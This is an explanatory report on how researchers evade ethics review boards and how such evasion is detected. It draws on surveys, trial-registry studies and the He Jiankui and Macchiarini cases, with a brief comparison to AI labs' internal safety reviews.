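# How insiders evade institutional research review and how evasion gets detected

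## What does research review check, and how and why do insiders get round it?

Research review is a check that an institution requires before work may begin or continue. Hospitals and universities use ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, to review research on people. Companies that develop the most capable AI models now run roughly similar internal safety reviews, in which someone must judge the risk before staff may train, use or release a model.

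Some insiders evade these checks. Evasion here means knowingly doing work that needed review without a valid approval that covers it. Medicine has a long record of evasion, documented in official inquiries and retracted papers, so most of the evidence about how it is detected is medical.

### What an approval covers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) applies to research on people that a US federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Researchers call its central part the Common Rule. The rule requires a review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Approval normally takes a majority vote at a meeting. The chair or an experienced member can approve certain low-risk studies, or minor changes to a study already under way, without a board vote, but only the full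 board can turn a study down.

What a researcher submits is mostly paper. There is a proposal (the protocol) describing what will happen to participants, a sample consent form and, once the study is running, progress reports and reports of any injuries. The board asks whether the study keeps risks as low as sound design allows, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. It also looks at how the researcher will choose participants, obtain their consent and protect their data. Boards are not supposed to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. (An AI lab's safety review has something close to the opposite brief, since much of its business is what a finished model might do in the world.)

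An approval permits only the research in the protocol, at a particular institution, within any constraints the board has set. A researcher who wants to make a change, such as adding a new group of participants, must submit an amendment and wait for the board to approve it, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants. Studies that needed the full board also go through continuing review at least once a year, until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. If a study strays from the terms of its approval, the board can suspend or end that approval.

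Exempt research includes ordinary classroom research on teaching methods, anonymous surveys, taste tests of wholesome food and reanalysis of public data. Other work falls outside the rule because it is not research, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A homework exercise is not research, but it probably becomes research if someone sets it in order to publish the answers. The classification therefore depends partly on what the researcher intends, and the exemption clause does not specify who decides.

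Reviewers see only what the researcher chose to send them, unless they go looking for more. The Common Rule gives boards some ways to do that. They must have a written procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the investigators to verify that nothing material has changed, and they may send an observer to watch the consent process or the research itself. But both powers apply to studies already submitted to the board, so a board could use them diligently and still never learn of an experiment that nobody submitted.

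### Five types of evasion

Much of the material on everyday evasion comes from the research ethicist Patricia Keith-Spiegel and the psychologist Gerald Koocher, who collected researchers' stories about their boards. The plainest type of evasion is never submitting the work. In *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), an interview about the stories, Keith-Spiegel described an investigator who thought his board's consent requirements were too strict and so did not seek approval for his protocols, taking the chance that someone might notice he had published without it. A closely related type is starting early. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), an interview with Koocher a month later, includes an investigator who routinely began collecting data before her approval arrived because she thought reviews took too long.

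Other evaders forge an approval, as He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist behind the first gene-edited babies, did with an ethics certificate. Researchers can also use a genuine approval for a study it was not given for. *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals* reports that one approval number appeared 248 times at a research institute in Marseille, on studies with significantly different subjects, samples and countries.

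Departing from the approved protocol is subtler. One of Keith-Spiegel's investigators submitted protocols that omitted or distorted the parts he expected his board to object to, so the study on file differed somewhat from the one he meant to run. Finally, some insiders mislabel their work as exempt or as something other than research. Another investigator gathered most of her data as regular coursework and then, when she liked what she saw, asked the board for permission to use the existing data.

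These types leave different traces.

| Type of evasion | What the committee's files hold | Where the violation would show |
|---|---|---|
| Work never submitted | Nothing | A paper, a budget line or a group of participants with no matching approval; members of the team |
| Forged or invented approval | Nothing under that number | The committee, once someone asks it to confirm the approval |
| One approval stretched over other studies | A genuine approval for different work | The approved protocol read beside the paper; one number on many papers |
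| Departure from the protocol | A genuine approval for the study as described | Consent forms and raw data read beside the protocol; staff and participants |
| Work mislabelled as exempt | An exemption, or nothing | The dates and stated purpose of the data collection; the students or patients involved |

A phone call to the committee should expose a forged approval. A departure from the protocol is probably the hardest evasion to detect from outside, because every document is genuine and only people close to the work, or someone reading its raw records, can tell that the study didn't follow the protocol.

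Many researchers do not know the rules, so a study without valid approval is not always an evasion. *Researcher awareness and submission practices to ethics committees in Saudi Arabia* covers 870 researchers. Of those who had submitted a protocol to a committee, 87% were aware of their institution's procedures, compared with 49% of those who had not (some of whom may have had nothing to submit). Spellecy and May (2012) also noted that researchers commonly misunderstand which studies qualify for exempt or expedited review.

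Universities have procedures for such mistakes. *Data Collection without IRB Approval* (2015), from the University of California, Santa Barbara, requires the work to stop until the board has reviewed it. Remedies after that include collecting the data again, asking participants for new consent and retraining the researchers. Error and evasion look alike at first because both involve a study with no matching approval. They differ in what the researcher knew, and a false statement, such as an invented approval number, is good evidence of that.

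Leaders who openly overrule a review are not evading it either. Under the Common Rule, an institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. A dean who openly approved a refused study would be breaking the rule without hiding it. In a company that writes its own review rules, the chief executive may well have the power to approve a study that reviewers refused. Using that power could be reckless, but the decision is on record under the executive's name, so no one has to investigate to find it.

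### Why they do it

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argued in *The IRB paradox* (2005) that boards may provoke some of the deceit themselves. They drew on organisational justice theory, which concerns fairness in the workplace and predicts that people misbehave more when they regard a system as arbitrary or biased. Fairness here covers whether the procedure is consistent and gives those affected a voice, how decision-makers treat people, and how well they explain a refusal. As an example of a poor explanation, Keith-Spiegel described a board that delivered bad news on a form letter with an X in the box for "Disapproved". Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argued that investigators who feel wronged may then resort to deception that boards "will rarely detect".

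The stories are consistent with this. In one, an investigator lost two appeals and then submitted a paper that used contrived data and reported that his procedures conformed to the board's requirements. But the evidence is anecdotal. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel sent out more than a thousand anonymous questionnaires, and some recipients telephoned to tell their stories, which the two then adapted for publication. People with a grievance are the most likely to make such calls.

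Keith-Spiegel also ran an experiment in which researchers read about an investigator who committed some form of scientific misconduct after his board turned him down. The board treated him more fairly in some versions than in others. Readers who thought it had treated him unfairly were much more sympathetic to him, even though they disagreed with what he did. This shows how people judge someone who evades review, but not why people evade it. It may still matter for detection, since sympathetic colleagues are presumably slower to report.

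Larger surveys found the same pattern. *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* links a sense of unfair treatment to more self-reported misbehaviour among scientists. *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010) found the same link in a survey mailed to 5,000 faculty members at 50 leading American research universities. *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior* compared possible causes among 1,298 researchers in Amsterdam. Research climate accounted for 22% of the variation in how much misbehaviour they perceived, and individual characteristics for 7%. But only 17% of those invited responded, and the same people rated both the climate and the amount of misbehaviour, so a generally disgruntled researcher would rate the climate as worse and misbehaviour as more common.

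Evasion could also lead researchers to see review as unfair, since those who have already skipped a requirement have good reason to decide that it was unreasonable. Testing the theory would require changing how a board treats researchers and then counting evasions, which none of these surveys did. Unfair review probably pushes some researchers into deceit, but no one knows how many.

Most of Keith-Spiegel's examples came from social and behavioural researchers, partly because she is one, and she thought the more extreme kinds of circumvention less likely in biomedicine, where the risk to participants may be greater. Her examples may not explain evasion there, since a psychologist annoyed about a consent form may have little in common with a doctor hiding an experimental treatment. Koocher mentioned a financial motive that polite letters from the board would do little to change. An administrator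 had told him of investigators who employed dozens of people and would have to lay them off if the funding stopped.

### How many admit to it

The best-known figures come from *Scientists behaving badly* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005), which reports a 2002 survey of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Usable answers came from 1,768 mid-career scientists (a 52% response rate) and 1,479 early-career scientists (43%). Respondents answered yes or no to a list of things they might have done in the past three years. Of all 3,247, 0.3% (about ten people) said they had ignored major requirements for protecting human subjects, and 7.6% said they had got round requirements they regarded as minor. Six compliance officers, consulted separately, had placed both items among the ten most serious on the list, and all six thought either could lead to sanctions.

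Martinson and colleagues expected their numbers to be too low. People under-report their own misconduct even when they are anonymous, and those with the most to hide may not have returned the questionnaire. The percentages also include every respondent, even any who never studied people, so the rate among researchers bound by the rules could be higher. But getting round a minor requirement need not mean working without approval, so the 7.6% is not a rate of evasion in the sense used here.

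Bain, Ebuenyi and Noubiap asked more directly in a newer survey, *Research and Publication Ethics Knowledge and Practices*. They contacted 500 health and life scientists around the world, and 264 replied. Of these, 41.7% said they had at some point run a study on people without prior ethical approval, although 83% worked at institutions with an ethics committee. When asked about obstacles to approval, 47.3% named bureaucracy and only 3.8% named slow decisions. But only 22% knew that an ethics code existed, so some of the unapproved studies must have resulted from ignorance.

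*Questionable research practices of medical and dental faculty in Pakistan* (Fahim, Sadaf and colleagues, 2024) reported even higher numbers. Among 654 faculty members, 61% had more than once conducted a study on people without approval, and another 30% had done so once. More than once, 89% had gathered data as "program evaluation" while intending to use it for research. This is almost exactly the mislabelling Keith-Spiegel described, and honest error is an unlikely explanation because the question specified intent.

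These figures can't be read as national or global rates, because nobody knows whom the respondents represent. Fahim and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook and WhatsApp groups, and Bain and colleagues also sent out their link through WhatsApp and similar channels. In the Pakistani results, 68% also admitted to fabricating data more than once, which is either an appalling finding or a sign that some people misread the questions. The counts for breaking ethics rules are identical to those for pressuring students into taking part in studies, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table. A smaller survey at an Ethiopian university, *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, produced lower figures, with 17.2% of 244 respondents having failed to obtain proper informed consent.

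Much of the gap between 0.3% and 91% comes from differences in wording, sampling and the period each question covered. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, a cross-national study of questionable research practices, describes surveys as the most feasible large-scale method but lists several threats to their validity. One can safely conclude little more than that evasion extends beyond a handful of notorious cases. The surveys also don't report whether or how the evaders were detected.

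### Trigger and confirmation

A detection route is the kind of person or process that brings a violation to light, such as a colleague, a journal, a public registry of trials, an audit or a reporter. In each case, it helps to separate the trigger, which first raised suspicion, from the confirmation, the inquiry that established the facts. The inquiry usually leaves more records, so anyone who counts cases by who proved them will credit investigators with discoveries that began with a worried nurse or a puzzled reader.

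The Office for Human Research Protections, part of the US health department (HHS), reviews allegations of noncompliance and decides whether to open a for-cause evaluation. In these cases the allegation raises the suspicion, and any confirmation comes separately, from the evaluation. The office also conducts surveillance evaluations without prior suspicion, where a single visit might both raise a suspicion and confirm it, and it responds to incident reports from the institutions themselves.

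A smaller case, from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, follows the same pattern. An editor asked an author for an English translation of the study's ethics approval or exemption. The translation showed two review dates, both after the manuscript was first submitted, so the ethics committee had reviewed a study that was already written up. The editor rejected the paper. On appeal, the author gave a start date for data collection that differed from the one in the original manuscript. A late approval doesn't show whether the author knew that approval had to come first, so confirming evasion would take more evidence, starting with the ethics committee's file and dated records of the data collection.

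## How did a trial registry expose the gene-edited babies experiment, and how often do registries reveal hidden trials?

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a clinical trial, ideally before they enrol the first participant. Medical journals began requiring registration mainly to stop companies and academics from hiding disappointing results, not to catch forged ethics approvals. But in November 2018 a reporter found an entry in a Chinese registry for a trial meant to produce gene-edited babies, and within two days the hospital named on its ethics approval had disowned the trial.

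### The approval and the other deceptions

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He planned to use CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at a chosen place, to disable the CCR5 gene in human embryos. This gene produces a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. The volunteers were couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Washing the sperm, a standard procedure, already kept the father from infecting the child, so the edit could only help against infection later in life.

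*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen) reports that He Jiankui applied for ethics approval from the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital on 7 March 2017, on a form that carried the signatures of seven members of its ethics committee. The committee's chair, Lin Zhitong, was a hospital administrator and a former director of Direct Genomics, a company He had founded. Even a genuine approval might not have covered the work. Marchione, who reported the births for the Associated Press (AP), noted that HarMoniCare was not among the four hospitals that He said had provided embryos for the research or the pregnancy attempts. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also ruled out implanting genetically modified embryos, though *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes those guidelines as non-binding.

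The ethics form was one deception among several. Chinese rules bar people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and a provincial investigation found that He Jiankui had other people take blood tests in the volunteers' place, as Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reported. A court later found that he had fabricated information so that doctors unknowingly implanted edited embryos into two women, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. He had told Marchione that some hospital staff were not informed in order to protect the participants' privacy. That might justify hiding a patient's HIV status, but it is hard to see how it justifies hiding the editing of an embryo from a doctor.

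The participants may not have understood the project either, because their consent forms described it as AIDS vaccine development. Chen and colleagues add that He Jiankui concealed his interests in genetics companies from the couples he recruited.

### The people who knew

He Jiankui did not keep the plan very secret. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist He hired, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew about or suspected the experiment before the news broke. Cohen traced what many of them did.

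Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas, who had supervised He's doctorate, was the most closely involved. Deem attended the first consent meeting in June 2017 and told the AP he was sure the couples understood the risks. His lawyers later denied that he had met the parents of the edited children, or anyone else whose embryos the team edited. *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, in The Scientist, relays a later report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which he also denies. Rice investigated him, and he left in the summer of 2020. Yu Jun, a genome scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also attended that consent meeting. Yu told Cohen that he was chatting with Deem about something else and did not know that He meant to implant edited embryos.

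Others advised against the experiment. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, said he discouraged it and, when He ignored him, urged him to get the proper ethical and regulatory approvals. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, heard in January 2018 that an ethics panel had approved the study. Porteus spent more than half an hour explaining why it was wrong, and assumed he had talked He out of it. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried over several conversations to slow He down. Neither Porteus nor Hurlbut realised that the trial was already under way by the time of those January meetings. Rudolf Jaenisch of MIT said in MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) that he had called the idea nuts when He described it, before any pregnancy, and that He never told him any more.

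It is harder to explain the silence of people who knew about a pregnancy. In April 2018 He told several contacts from Direct Genomics that a woman was carrying edited embryos. Quake replied with congratulations. Bill Efcavitch, a scientific adviser to the company, privately hoped that the attempt would fail. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who also advised the company, objected that He was risking the child's health for no real medical need, and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Pei Duanqing, a stem cell scientist in Guangzhou, reportedly learned of the implanted embryos a few months before the news broke and criticised He strongly. (This comes from two unnamed sources, and Pei declined to discuss it.)

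Stanford later cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus without publishing details of its review. In Cohen's account, nobody in this circle reported the matter to He's university, the hospital or a regulator. Several of them argued with He in private, as a decent colleague might, but this did nothing to expose the experiment because he was the only person who heard their objections.

### The registry entry

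The twins were born in the autumn of 2018. He Jiankui and Ferrell planned to announce the births a month or two after an international genome-editing summit in Hong Kong in late November, with a journal paper and an exclusive AP story appearing together. They chose the journal *Nature*, which requires authors to register any clinical trial before submitting a paper about it.

MIT Technology Review reports that on 8 November, He Jiankui complied by posting a description of the trial to the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, along with its ethics approval and genetic data on the twins. The first couples had agreed to take part seventeen months earlier. His team had submitted the paper to *Nature* by about 19 November.

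The reporter Antonio Regalado found the documents and wrote about them in MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018), published on 25 November. The documents described editing embryos before transferring them into women, and included results of genetic tests on fetuses as old as 24 weeks. Regalado could not tell whether any child had been born, and He Jiankui declined to comment. The story also reported that He Jiankui had recently hired a publicist, commissioned an opinion poll on gene editing and begun talking to ethics advisers. Those were hints that something was coming, so Regalado probably did not find the documents by idly browsing a database.

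He then announced the births in a series of YouTube videos, and the AP published the report it had been preparing. *Nature* cancelled its review on 26 November. According to one person who saw some of the correspondence, the journal said it did so because He's university had denied knowing about the work. On 29 November, the Chinese government ordered the team to stop (AP, 2018).

The registry exposed the trial even though it had rejected the application. Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* reported that the registry notified He on 8 November, the day he applied, that the trial did not meet its requirements. Twenty days later, he had still not answered its questions about the ethics review, consent, research design and funding.

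The registry seems to have displayed the entry while the application was unresolved and left it up afterwards. According to the registry, the entry was uploaded on 8 November and updated on 30 November (Wei, 2018, *China Gene-Editing Scientist's Project Rejected For WHO Database*). The stated reason for rejection was that the applicants could not provide data on individual participants. Caixin found the entry marked as suspended from 30 November. Two years later, Jurić, Zlatin and Marušić (2022), in *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials*, still found it there, listed as withdrawn. He's trial should therefore be described as "posted" rather than "registered".

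The registry's staff therefore had the ethics approval, and doubts about it, more than two weeks before the story ran. None of these accounts mentions the staff contacting the hospital, although one call would probably have settled those doubts. The staff treated the gaps as a reason to refuse an application, and it was a reporter who recognized that they were newsworthy. BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos* reports that the same registry also held a second late entry from He, for a trial targeting a different gene in human embryos.

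### The denial, the findings and the verdict

The registry documents named HarMoniCare, so reporters knew whom to ask. On 27 November the hospital denied any involvement, said it suspected a fabricated document and reported the case to the police, according to Wang and Yang's *Criticism pours in on gene editing claim* (2018). Its general manager said every member of the ethics committee denied signing, although the signatures looked like theirs. The hospital also said the committee had never met to discuss the project. A former director of medical affairs, whose name was on the form, told reporters the signatures could be fakes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment*. The city's health commission added that nobody had registered the experiment with the local medical ethics commission, a second record that anyone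 with access could have checked since March 2017.

The hospital's denial does not fit with an earlier statement by Lin Zhitong, who spoke to Marchione as head of the ethics panel and defended the project, saying, "We think this is ethical." Lin may have supported the work personally without the committee ever considering it, or the hospital may have known more than it admitted.

The provincial investigators announced in January 2019 that He had recruited the couples with a fake ethical review certificate. The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) adds that he forged the documents "through other parties", whom it does not name. His university ended his contract the same day.

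On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two associates of illegal medical practice, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). By then a second woman had given birth, bringing the number of edited children to three. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical institution in Guangdong, received two years. Qin Jinzhou, an embryologist in He's laboratory, received a suspended 18-month sentence. All three pleaded guilty. By 2023 He was working in a laboratory again, and he told Ruwitch (2023) that he hoped to start new human trials in 2025.

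Outsiders have seen very little of the evidence. Cohen pointed out that the investigators published no proof and included no one from outside, and Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the court released nothing, so everyone depended on Xinhua's report. Forgery is still the most likely explanation, given the guilty pleas and how quickly the supposed signatories disowned the form. It is still unclear who produced the signatures and what Lin knew.

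### What would have happened without the journal's rule?

The experiment would almost certainly have become public soon anyway. This is an inference, but the records of He's plans give it some support. He wanted credit for the work. The AP already had his manuscripts and had sent copies in confidence to at least three senior American researchers. One of them, the gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru, was appalled by the data. A text message that Cohen obtained shows that He had considered announcing the births around 20 November, before his staff and Quake pressed him to wait for a published paper. The registration rule probably brought the news forward by a month or two.

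It also changed who told the story first, and that may have mattered more. *Nature*'s editors had initially thought the paper worth sending to reviewers. Without Regalado's story, they would have had no public denial from the university to act on, and the forged approval might have gone through peer review unchallenged. When the medical journal *JAMA* considered a version of the paper in December, one reviewer, the Harvard geneticist George Church, did notice that it was unclear whether the hospital that approved the experiment was the one where the twins were conceived and born. But Church was reading after the scandal, when everyone was looking for problems. HarMoniCare would presumably have objected once it saw its name in the paper, but by then the paper would already have been published.

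The rule did not protect the twins, who had already been born, or the third child, whose mother was already pregnant. A requirement that takes effect when a researcher wants to publish comes too late to stop an experiment. It also would not have prevented He from starting a commercial clinic, which would not need to publish in a journal such as *Nature*. In August 2017 he asked a business contact to help find investors for a company offering what the contact called genetic medical tourism, and a year later he discussed opening a clinic with a New York fertility doctor.

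### How many trials are registered, and when?

*Nature*'s requirement is part of a wider practice that began in 2005. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes editors of several leading medical journals, announced in 2004 that those journals would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public registry. Trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before the first participant enrolled.

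Compliance with trial registration has been poor. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, pooled 40 earlier studies that had checked 8,773 published trials against registries. About 53% of the trials were registered. In the studies that also checked registration dates, about 20% of trials had been registered on time. Many of the trials were old, so current rates are probably higher.

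Al-Durra and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials*, examined 10,500 papers from 2018 that reported registered trials. Among those with usable dates, 41.7% had registered before enrolment began. Trials in journals belonging to the editors' committee were more likely to have registered in time, but of 286 late-registered trials in these journals, only eight came with an explanation. He Jiankui therefore had some reason for thinking that an entry posted seventeen months late would satisfy a leading journal.

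Researchers in his field have a somewhat better record. Jurić and colleagues examined 81 genome-editing trials and found that 67.9% were registered prospectively. Their sample, like that of Al-Durra and colleagues, included only registered trials, so neither figure accounts for trials that were never registered.

Late registration alone is weak evidence of evasion, because so many honest researchers register late. The few who explained the delay to journals mentioned not knowing the rule, forgetting to register and slow registration. *Efficacy of Tuina for Myopia in Children*, a recent protocol for a trial of a Chinese massage therapy, reports that the researchers applied to the Chinese registry at the start of their study, but its review took so long that recruitment and data collection had begun before the entry appeared. They had ethics approval and gave its number. A regulator that investigated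 every late entry would spend nearly all its time on researchers like these.

The registry entry exposed He because it described embryos and pregnancies, and a reader understood what that meant. Nobody appears to have counted how often a registry entry has been the first sign of an unapproved trial. The compliance studies do not answer this, since they compare registration dates with enrolment dates and do not check whether the ethics approval was real. Registries could make ethics approvals easier to verify. Only 13 of the 81 genome-editing trials gave the number or date of an ethics approval, so a reader suspicious of any of the other 68 would have had no specific approval to ask the committee about.

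### Matching papers to entries

A registry can also reveal a trial that is missing from it, if the trial left a record elsewhere, usually a published paper. If the paper prints a registration number, a reader can take a minute to look up the entry and compare its date with the start of enrolment and its description with what the paper reports.

Without a trial number, a paper has to be matched to its registry entry using other details. Jurić and colleagues used much the same method in the opposite direction, from entries to papers. They first checked the publications listed in the registry, then searched two large databases of medical papers for each trial's number. Finally, they searched for combinations of the treatment, the edited gene or cells, the disease, the trial phase and the investigators' names. That last step is often difficult because almost a third of the entries lacked information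 about the investigators. They found published results for 12 of the 81 trials. Many of the rest were still recruiting, so the low number is not alarming in itself.

A failed search does not prove that a trial is unregistered. Al-Durra and colleagues studied a sample of registered trials and found that about 29% of the papers did not print the registration number. When a paper omits the number, it is worth asking the authors for it and, if they can't supply one, checking whether an ethics committee has the study on file.

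Discrepancies between registrations and papers also need careful interpretation. Of the nine full papers that Jurić and colleagues found, five reported fewer participants than the registered plan. Someone could have left out patients with inconvenient results, or the papers could have been early reports. At least one was an early report, describing the first of 45 planned participants.

Matching registry entries to publications can't detect a trial that is neither registered nor published. Comparing an ethics committee's list of approvals with the registry would reveal approved trials that nobody registered, but the list won't include a trial whose researcher also avoided the committee. He's experiment was in this position until 8 November 2018. The evidence was in places that a registry search doesn't cover, such as the fertility clinics, the substituted blood samples and the inboxes of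 the people he had told.

### Registering trials automatically

After the scandal, several groups proposed more registration. A panel of experts suggested that the World Health Organization set up an international registry of all gene-editing experiments, and that journals refuse papers on unregistered projects. A group of Chinese ethicists included registration among six reforms they urged in *Nature* in 2019, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. But if a registry relies on researchers to come forward, someone hiding an experiment can still leave it out.

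Since January 2022, the UK's Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics review, has registered new drug trials itself instead of leaving this to researchers. It passes details from the approved application to a public registry called ISRCTN. Sponsors can ask to delay publication of some early trials. The scheme does not cover surgery, psychological treatments or most other research on people.

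Automatic registration should nearly eliminate unintentional failures to register among the trials it covers, since no one has to remember to do it. It cannot register a trial that no committee has seen, so the worst kind of evasion is still possible.

Automatic registration has an indirect benefit, however, which may matter more for detection. When half of all published trials are missing from the registries, a missing entry is little reason for suspicion. If every approved British drug trial has an entry by default, a paper on a trial without one becomes suspicious, and an editor can check in minutes. Automatic registration would also make a forged ethics certificate easier to detect. He Jiankui could write his own registry entry and attach the approval to it. If the entry comes from the ethics reviewers' own records, a forger can still fake the certificate but would have to explain why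 the registry has no matching trial.

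## When do colleagues and collaborators report an unapproved experiment?

Colleagues are often well placed to notice that an experiment lacks approval, but they may only object in private, as the people who knew of He Jiankui's plans did. Four doctors in Stockholm did report a celebrated surgeon in 2014, but their university took almost four years to accept most of what they said. In Illinois, a scientist injected people with a vaccine that no ethics committee had reviewed, and the story came out largely through those people.

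### The windpipe operations

At the end of 2010, the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini took up joint posts at the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, and Karolinska University Hospital. Over the next three years he replaced the windpipes of three patients with synthetic tubes seeded with bone marrow cells. One patient needed a second tube when the first began to collapse. The patients died in 2012, 2014 and 2017, according to the institute's timeline, *The Macchiarini case*.

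The hospital regarded the operations as last-resort care, which would not have needed ethics review. Kjell Asplund, a retired professor of medicine, led an inquiry for the hospital and concluded in Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016) that none of the patients had been in immediate danger of dying. He also concluded that the operations were research and that a review board would very probably have refused them. Some of the managers may honestly have misread the rules. Staff had mostly consulted the authorities informally by phone, which made misunderstandings easy.

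Macchiarini's 2011 paper on the first patient, in the medical journal *The Lancet*, is harder to excuse. It stated that "the transplant procedure was approved by the local scientific ethics committee". The university asked Gerdin, a retired professor from Uppsala, to investigate, and he reported in *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014* (2015) that the regional ethics board had no application for the project. Macchiarini defended the sentence by citing a senior colleague's account of talking to regulators, the research ethics committee and the hospital's chief physicians. Gerdin found that this account dealt only with the medical ethics of the operation, and he judged the claim of approval false.

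### What the four doctors saw

Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson worked at the hospital and did research at the university. In August 2014 they submitted a comparison of six of Macchiarini's papers with his patients' medical records, which the journals' reviewers would not normally have seen.

*The Lancet* paper reported that five months after the operation the first patient had no symptoms and an almost normal airway. Gerdin thought the patient probably had no symptoms at that point, but found nothing to show how the authors knew. Three days before the paper appeared online, the man was back in the hospital in poor condition and had lost seven kilograms. The paper also described a tissue sample taken a week after surgery, but neither the doctors nor Gerdin could find any record of it. A sample taken at eight weeks showed no well-developed layer of cells,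 although the paper included a picture of one.

A 2012 review article went further, saying that the tube had a healthy lining after eight months. Macchiarini told Gerdin that this claim was based on an examination on 14 February 2012. But he and his co-authors had returned the corrected proofs on 5 February, and the examination found a suspected fistula, an abnormal opening between the airway and its surroundings. A third paper reported that another patient's graft showed no inflammation after five months, but her records described an infection and an established fistula.

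The doctors also asked whether the first patient's cancer had come back before Macchiarini operated. Gerdin found no laboratory result confirming the recurrence and no sign that anyone had examined the tissue removed in surgery. He called the question serious enough for the hospital to consider its own investigation.

Three of the four complainants were co-authors of the paper on the third patient, and Grinnemo was also a co-author of the 2011 *Lancet* paper. He had supplied its description of the patient's condition on leaving hospital. The complaint came nearly three years after that paper was submitted. Being involved in this way gives a colleague knowledge but also a reason to stay quiet. The six papers had 43 authors in total, and only these three joined the complaint, though many of the others may have known little about the patients.

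### The university clears Macchiarini

The hospital had acted before any formal complaint. Once the head of thoracic surgery fully understood the results, he stopped Macchiarini from operating there. In November 2013 the hospital let Macchiarini's contract end, despite pressure from the university to extend it. The university continued to employ him, and his department approved outside work in Krasnodar, Russia, where he began a clinical study of the same kind of surgery.

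Grinnemo described the patients' condition to the university's head, Anders Hamsten, on 21 February 2014, according to the doctors' own account in Sjukhusläkaren, a Swedish magazine for hospital doctors. They say Hamsten replied that Macchiarini could go on operating outside Sweden. The doctors submitted written complaints that June and August, the first about an experiment on rats. In November the *New York Times* published the allegations from a leaked copy. The publicity all but forced Hamsten to promise an external inquiry, according to *How the Karolinska protected Paolo Macchiarini* (Elliott, 2024), an extract from his book on whistleblowers in medical research.

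Simonson told Elliott that managers said the four had violated patient privacy and would lose their jobs immediately. That didn't happen, but in December they learned that they would receive a formal warning, the last step before dismissal. The university also reported them to the police, who questioned Corbascio. Elliott calls the privacy accusation baseless, because the four had removed patients' identities from their report and Corbascio had applied in advance for permission to use the records. Elliott's account relies heavily on the doctors' memories, but Asplund's inquiry also criticised the early focus on whether they had opened records unlawfully, and said that staff could see this as a repressive measure against people who point out wrongdoing.

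Gerdin reported in May 2015 that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Hamsten overruled him in August, saying in a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2015) that the papers contained "certain flaws but nothing that can be considered scientific misconduct". He relied on new material in Macchiarini's defence without asking Gerdin's opinion of it. In *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, an external inquiry for the university's board, Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016) criticised that omission and called the decision poorly justified. They also found that the university had sent none of six complaints about Macchiarini to the national ethics board, although Swedish rules directed it to do so.

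### The reversal and its aftermath

The Swedish medicines agency had already reported the hospital to the police in April 2015 over the drugs used in the transplants, and the health inspectorate did the same in June over the missing ethics review. The country's main research funder stopped paying Macchiarini, but in November the university gave him a contract for another year.

In January 2016, *Vanity Fair* reported that Macchiarini had lied on his CV, and Swedish television broadcast a three-part documentary that showed patients suffering and dying after the transplants. Within a month Hamsten had resigned and the university had reopened the case. It dismissed Macchiarini in March. The main allegations were almost two years old by then, so the documentary probably swayed the university more by making its position impossible to defend in public than by adding facts.

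The university found Macchiarini guilty of misconduct over the rat experiment in December 2016 and over the other six papers in June 2018. Prosecutors closed their investigation in 2017 and reopened it a year later. In June 2023 an appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for three counts of aggravated assault, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The journals have been slower to act. In August 2026 Elsevier said it would soon investigate two more of his papers, over a year after two critics asked it to retract them, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers* (2026).

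The doctors kept their jobs through the first threats, but Grinnemo told Elliott that he couldn't sleep and that friends stopped returning his calls. Corbascio thought he and Grinnemo were the most hated people at Karolinska. The university published a brief apology in December 2016. Andréasson, the university's chief press officer, and Elliott later argued in the *New York Review of Books* about the university's record. Elliott called the apology laughably inadequate because it concerned a single finding about one paper.

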